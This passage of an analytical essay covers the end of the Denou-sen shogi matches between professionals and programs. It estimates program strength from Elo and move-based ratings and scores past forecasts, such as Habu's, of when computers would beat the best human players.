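In 2017 the Eio was Amahiko Sato, who was also the Meijin. The organisers went back to one-day games with five hours per player. Kimura says they thought hard about what would suit a human, and considered three hours rather short and six tiring. He believed that five hours, followed by a minute a move, let a professional play at full strength. Yamasaki had lost the longer games, which also makes it hard to attribute Sato's defeat to the time limit.

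Sato lost to Ponanza on 1 April and again on 20 May. Kosaku describes Ponanza's play as close to a complete victory. Kimura found the result bitter but said professionals had to accept it. Looking back, he noticed that Ponanza had won all seven of its games in the series since 2013, and thought it might have passed the professionals early on. He admitted he had not wanted to believe this at the time.

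### Why the series ended

By 2017 the Denou-sen had largely settled whether a program could beat a top professional. Sato, the holder of the oldest title, lost both games to Ponanza that year under conditions that Kimura considered fair. Another tournament winner had done the same a year earlier. Kimura doubted that anyone would want to challenge a program again. Ponanza was retired from the championship for programs after beating Sato, and Kosaku records no further contests between humans and programs on equal terms.

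The professionals' tournament for the Eio title continued without the computer matches and became one of the major title competitions from its third edition, in the 2017 season. Kimura thinks Yonenaga's original plan had succeeded by then, because the matches had benefited the players and the Association and given fans more shogi to watch.

Neither Habu nor Watanabe played in the Denou-sen. The Association chose the players for the team matches, and from 2016 Habu could have faced Ponanza only by winning the Eio tournament. The series therefore never included the game Habu had been asked about in 1996.

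## How strong the programs were, and how each prediction scores

Sato's defeat in 2017 gives only a latest possible date for when programs passed the best humans. They may have been strong enough for years before the Association let one play a Meijin.

### The declaration of 2015

When the Information Processing Society ended its project in November 2015, Matsubara wrote that programs had caught up with the top professionals as of February that year. He meant that a program would probably win more games than it lost over a long series, but would not win every time.

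Matsubara gave no figures of his own. For the analysis he cited a two-page article by Yoshiyuki Kotani, a computer scientist, in the August 2014 issue of the Society's magazine. The article looked back at that spring's Denou-sen, and its title asked whether programs had reached the level of the best human players. It appeared six months before February 2015, so that date was either a projection or came from work Matsubara did not cite. Matsubara had also led the project whose success he was announcing. His declaration is an informed opinion, valuable mainly because it defines what catching up means.

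Other people close to computer shogi chose different dates. Kosaku thinks several strong programs came near the top human level around April 2011. In October 2015, Takizawa still called the top programs and top humans equally strong in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* (2015). Part of the disagreement is over wording, since a program can be near the best humans for years before it is ahead of them.

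### What a short match can show

Elo ratings express Matsubara's idea of a long series as a number. If a player is rated *d* points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

If there are no draws, *E* is the chance of winning a game. Between equal players, *d* is 0 and each has a 50 per cent chance, so a given player wins a two-game match 2–0 a quarter of the time. A program 200 points stronger than its opponent would win each game with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76 per cent, and would win 2–0 about 58 per cent of the time. It would still lose a five-game match about 9 per cent of the time.

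Ponanza's 2–0 win over Sato is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a program 200 points stronger than him would win 2–0 only a little more than twice as often as an equal one. The professionals' 3–2 win in 2015 would have been unusual, but not shocking, even if every program had been 200 points stronger than its opponent and had no faults.

Ponanza's seven straight wins are better evidence. A program level with its opponents would win seven in a row less than once in a hundred tries. To have a 5 per cent chance of doing so, Ponanza would have needed about a 65 per cent chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 110 rating points. But this calculation assumes one program playing one opponent, whereas Ponanza changed from year to year and its opponents ranged from a 4-dan to the Meijin. Singling out Ponanza, which turned out to be the most successful program, also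 makes the evidence look more conclusive than it is.

An unbroken run of wins also sets no upper limit on strength, because a higher rating always makes the run more likely. This problem can arise with human players too. *将棋の最年少プロ棋士藤井聡太の強さを測る* (Takatsu, Takada and Hirata, 2018) discusses how to rate Souta Fujii, who won his first 29 games as a professional.

### Rating the Meijins

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program YSS, tried to measure the professionals' strength more directly. In *将棋名人のレーティングと棋譜分析* (2014), he rated past and present Meijins first by their results and then by their moves.

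He used the results of 56,098 games. Each male professional started at 1500, and after every game a player's rating changed by 16 times the difference between the actual and the expected score. At the end of June 2014 Habu led with 1983 points, followed by Toyoshima with 1871. Watanabe had 1838 and Amahiko Sato 1792. The formula gives Habu an expected score of about 75 per cent against Sato.

Toyoshima, who is on this list, had beaten YSS in the Denou-sen three months earlier, which counts against the view that no top player had faced a program by 2015. Matsubara's definition of a top professional excludes him because it is based on titles held over several years.

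Yamashita also found that ratings are unreliable between groups that rarely play each other, a problem that affects any comparison between humans and programs. Women professionals play mostly one another, and when he started them at 1500 as well, their ratings came out much too high. Ichiyo Shimizu, who had won 65 per cent of her games against women and 18 per cent of those against men, was rated 1578 with all her games included and 1286 once he left out the games between women. He corrected for this by starting women and amateurs at 1074. He could do so only because Shimizu had played 163 games against men. Professionals and programs had met in public only a handful of times, too few for a similar correction.

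Judging players by their moves helps when there are few games. Yamashita had Bonanza search 11 moves deep at each move of 6,470 games, including title matches, games from an online club and some between programs. From move 40 onwards, he recorded any drop in the evaluation of a player's position when that player departed from Bonanza's choice. He skipped positions in which one side was far ahead. A player's average mistake is the total drop divided by the number of moves considered.

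To turn this into a rating, he applied the same procedure to games from the online club, Shogi Club 24, between players with known ratings from 300 to 2700. He then fitted a straight line:

$$\text{rating}=4620-3148\times\text{average mistake}$$

An average mistake of 0.5, a little over half the value Bonanza gives a pawn, converts to a rating of 3046. Habu's play in title matches was rated 3246 and Watanabe's 2939. In a check on Hifumi Kato, a former Meijin, the ratings based on his moves closely followed those based on his results from 1970 onwards. About twenty games were enough for a stable estimate. Baba and Ito (2018), in *少ない棋譜からの将棋プレイヤ棋力推定手法の研究*, later found signs that fewer games would be enough if one used only positions close to even.

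The method works less well for programs. It rated NineDayFever, one of the strongest in 2014, at 3793, more than 500 points above Habu. Yamashita thought this was too high, with good reason. Bonanza would find no mistakes if it analysed its own games, so it probably underestimates the mistakes of similar programs. The rating also extrapolates the line well beyond its data, because none of the games used to fit it involved players rated much above 2700.

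A more cautious comparison uses NineDayFever's June 2014 rating of 3316 on the Floodgate server. That is 70 points above Habu's 3246, which gives the program an expected score of about 60 per cent. But when Yamashita repeated the analysis with a stronger program, GPSFish, the estimate for Habu was 3347, slightly above NineDayFever's rating. So the two look roughly level in mid-2014, provided that Floodgate and Shogi Club 24 ratings are about equivalent. Yamashita assumed they were, because the Floodgate scale had been set to match YSS's rating at the club in 2007.

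The programs probably overtook top human players sooner in fast games than in slow ones. Humans and programs both had ratings at Shogi Club 24, where the highest human rating in 2012 was 3312 and Ponanza reached 3453 in 2013. That gap gives Ponanza an expected score of about 69 per cent. Yamashita believed that most games between strong players there allowed a minute each and then 30 seconds a move. Professionals play worse under short time limits. He estimated that former Meijins played about 150 points worse in the NHK Cup, a fast television tournament, than in two-day title games.

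### The Floodgate ratings

The top rating on Floodgate was 3113 in May 2013 and 3998 in May 2017. By the formula, the leading program of 2017 would have scored more than 99 per cent against the leader of 2013. The top rating rose unevenly, by 139 points in the year to May 2014 and by 374 in the following year. A 374-point lead gives an expected score of about 90 per cent.

Habu's rating of 1983 and Ponanza's rating of 3113 cannot be compared until enough games connect the professionals with the programs. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so adding 1,000 points to every program's rating would not change their expected scores against each other. Floodgate games also allow only 15 minutes a side, and some entrants used much bigger computers than the Denou-sen allowed from 2014. Progress against other programs may not carry over fully to games against people.

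Professionals' practice games on Floodgate could have connected the groups. Kaneko and Tanaka (2013), two of the founders of GPS Shogi, write in *多数の計算機を活用したゲーム木探索技術の進歩* that their team, which ran Floodgate, added a version with four hours a side before the 2013 match, after hearing that professionals might practise on it. As far as they could tell, none did so seriously.

The Floodgate figures still help to narrow down the date. If the best program was about level with Habu in mid-2014, as Yamashita's figures suggest, the large gain over the next year would have put programs clearly ahead by the spring of 2015. That agrees with Matsubara's date of February 2015, but the estimate depends on several uncertain steps and could easily be off by a year or two in either direction.

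### Scoring the forecasts

Matches provide firmer dates than ratings do. An active professional (Shinichi Sato) and a Class A player (Miura) first lost in 2013, and the reigning Meijin in 2017. The scoring follows these rules:

- The 2013 loss by an active professional settles forecasts about professionals in general, and the Meijin's loss settles forecasts about the best players. "Top professional" could mean a Class A player or a Meijin, so that forecast gets both dates.
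- For forecasts about the best players, the 2015 declaration serves as an alternative.
- The error is the gap between the year forecast and the year of the event. A forecast is early if it named a year before the event and late if it named one after it.
- A forecast that humans will hold out for some period is right unless the event falls within the period. If it does, the time remaining is the minimum error.
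- "Never" is wrong once the event happens, but it has no error in years. A forecast without a date gets no number either.

| Claim | Settling event | Error in years | Error by the 2015 declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habu, 1996: a computer will beat him in 2015 | Meijin loses, 2017 | 2 early | 0 |
| Takizawa, 2004: a program will beat a professional "in the near future" | Active professional loses, 2013 | No date given | Does not apply |
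| Researchers, 2007: a program could beat a top professional by 2010 | Class A player loses, 2013 | 3 early | 5 early |
| The same | Meijin loses, 2017 | 7 early | 5 early |
| Watanabe, 2008: he can keep winning for ten years | Meijin loses, 2017 | At least 1 late | At least 3 late |
| Yonenaga, 2010: professionals will not lose yet | Active professional loses, 2013 | No date given | Does not apply |
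| Eiki Ito, 2011: computers will eventually beat the greatest players | Meijin loses, 2017 | Right, but no date given | Right, but no date given |

Habu's forecast is exact if the declaration counts as the computers' victory, two years early if Sato's defeat does, and two years late if Miura's does. But Miura is a poor substitute for Habu, and he lost to GPS Shogi when it was running on hundreds of computers. Kaneko and Tanaka estimate that this let the program search about four moves further ahead.

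Strictly speaking, nothing settled Habu's forecast, because he was asked when a computer would beat *him*. Sato isn't an ideal substitute, because Habu was about 200 points stronger if Yamashita's 2014 ratings still roughly held three years later. But a computer could have beaten Habu once before it was his equal, since a player rated 200 points below an opponent still wins about one game in four. If Habu had played programs regularly, he might well have lost a game before 2015.

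The match dates also depend on when the Association allowed the matches, which makes early forecasts look less accurate than they were and late ones look more accurate. The table leaves out the Association's 2010 plan to have the Meijin play in about five years, because the Association had a lot of influence over the date.

Watanabe's forecast is harder to score because he gave a minimum of ten years, not a date on which he would lose. Sato lost his second game 13 months before the ten years were up. Sato is a better substitute for Watanabe than for Habu, as Yamashita rated Sato and Watanabe only 46 points apart. Watanabe might still have won a game in 2017, but the Floodgate ratings make it hard to believe that he could have kept winning.

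Undated forecasts, such as Yonenaga's "not yet", get no numerical score because people can disagree about when they failed. A critic could say his failed within months, when Shimizu lost, while a defender could say it held for almost three years, until Shinichi Sato lost. Unlike Dreyfus on chess, no one in the table predicted that a computer would never win.

### Is Habu's answer remembered because it came close?

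Habu may have been lucky. If enough people name a year, somebody will come close, and people will keep repeating that answer. If ten professionals had each picked a year at random from a forty-year range that included 2017, the chance that at least one landed within two years of 2017 would be about 74 per cent. With thirty professionals, it would be about 98 per cent.

This objection doesn't apply to the answer's first publication, because Takizawa and Grimbergen reported it in 2000, before anyone could know whether it was right. But Takizawa, as a programmer, may have preferred a forecast that took programs seriously. That would have favoured optimistic forecasts about shogi programs, which happened to be nearer the truth than sceptical ones. Hindsight could also explain why the answer has stayed better known than others from the time.

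The 1998 article *Computer Shogi Will Come of Age* shows that Habu was not the only professional to give an opinion in those years. Whoever questioned him in 1996 may also have asked his colleagues. A full set of their answers would not change Habu's error, but it would show whether his view was unusual. If many of them also named years between 2010 and 2020, his view was common. If most said "never" or named a date decades away, he judged the programs much better than they did, though one good answer could still be luck.

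With the full set, one could also score the profession as a whole by taking the median answer, with "never" placed after every named year. An average would not work, because "never" is not a number. However close Habu came, the median answer would have been wrong if more than half had answered "never".
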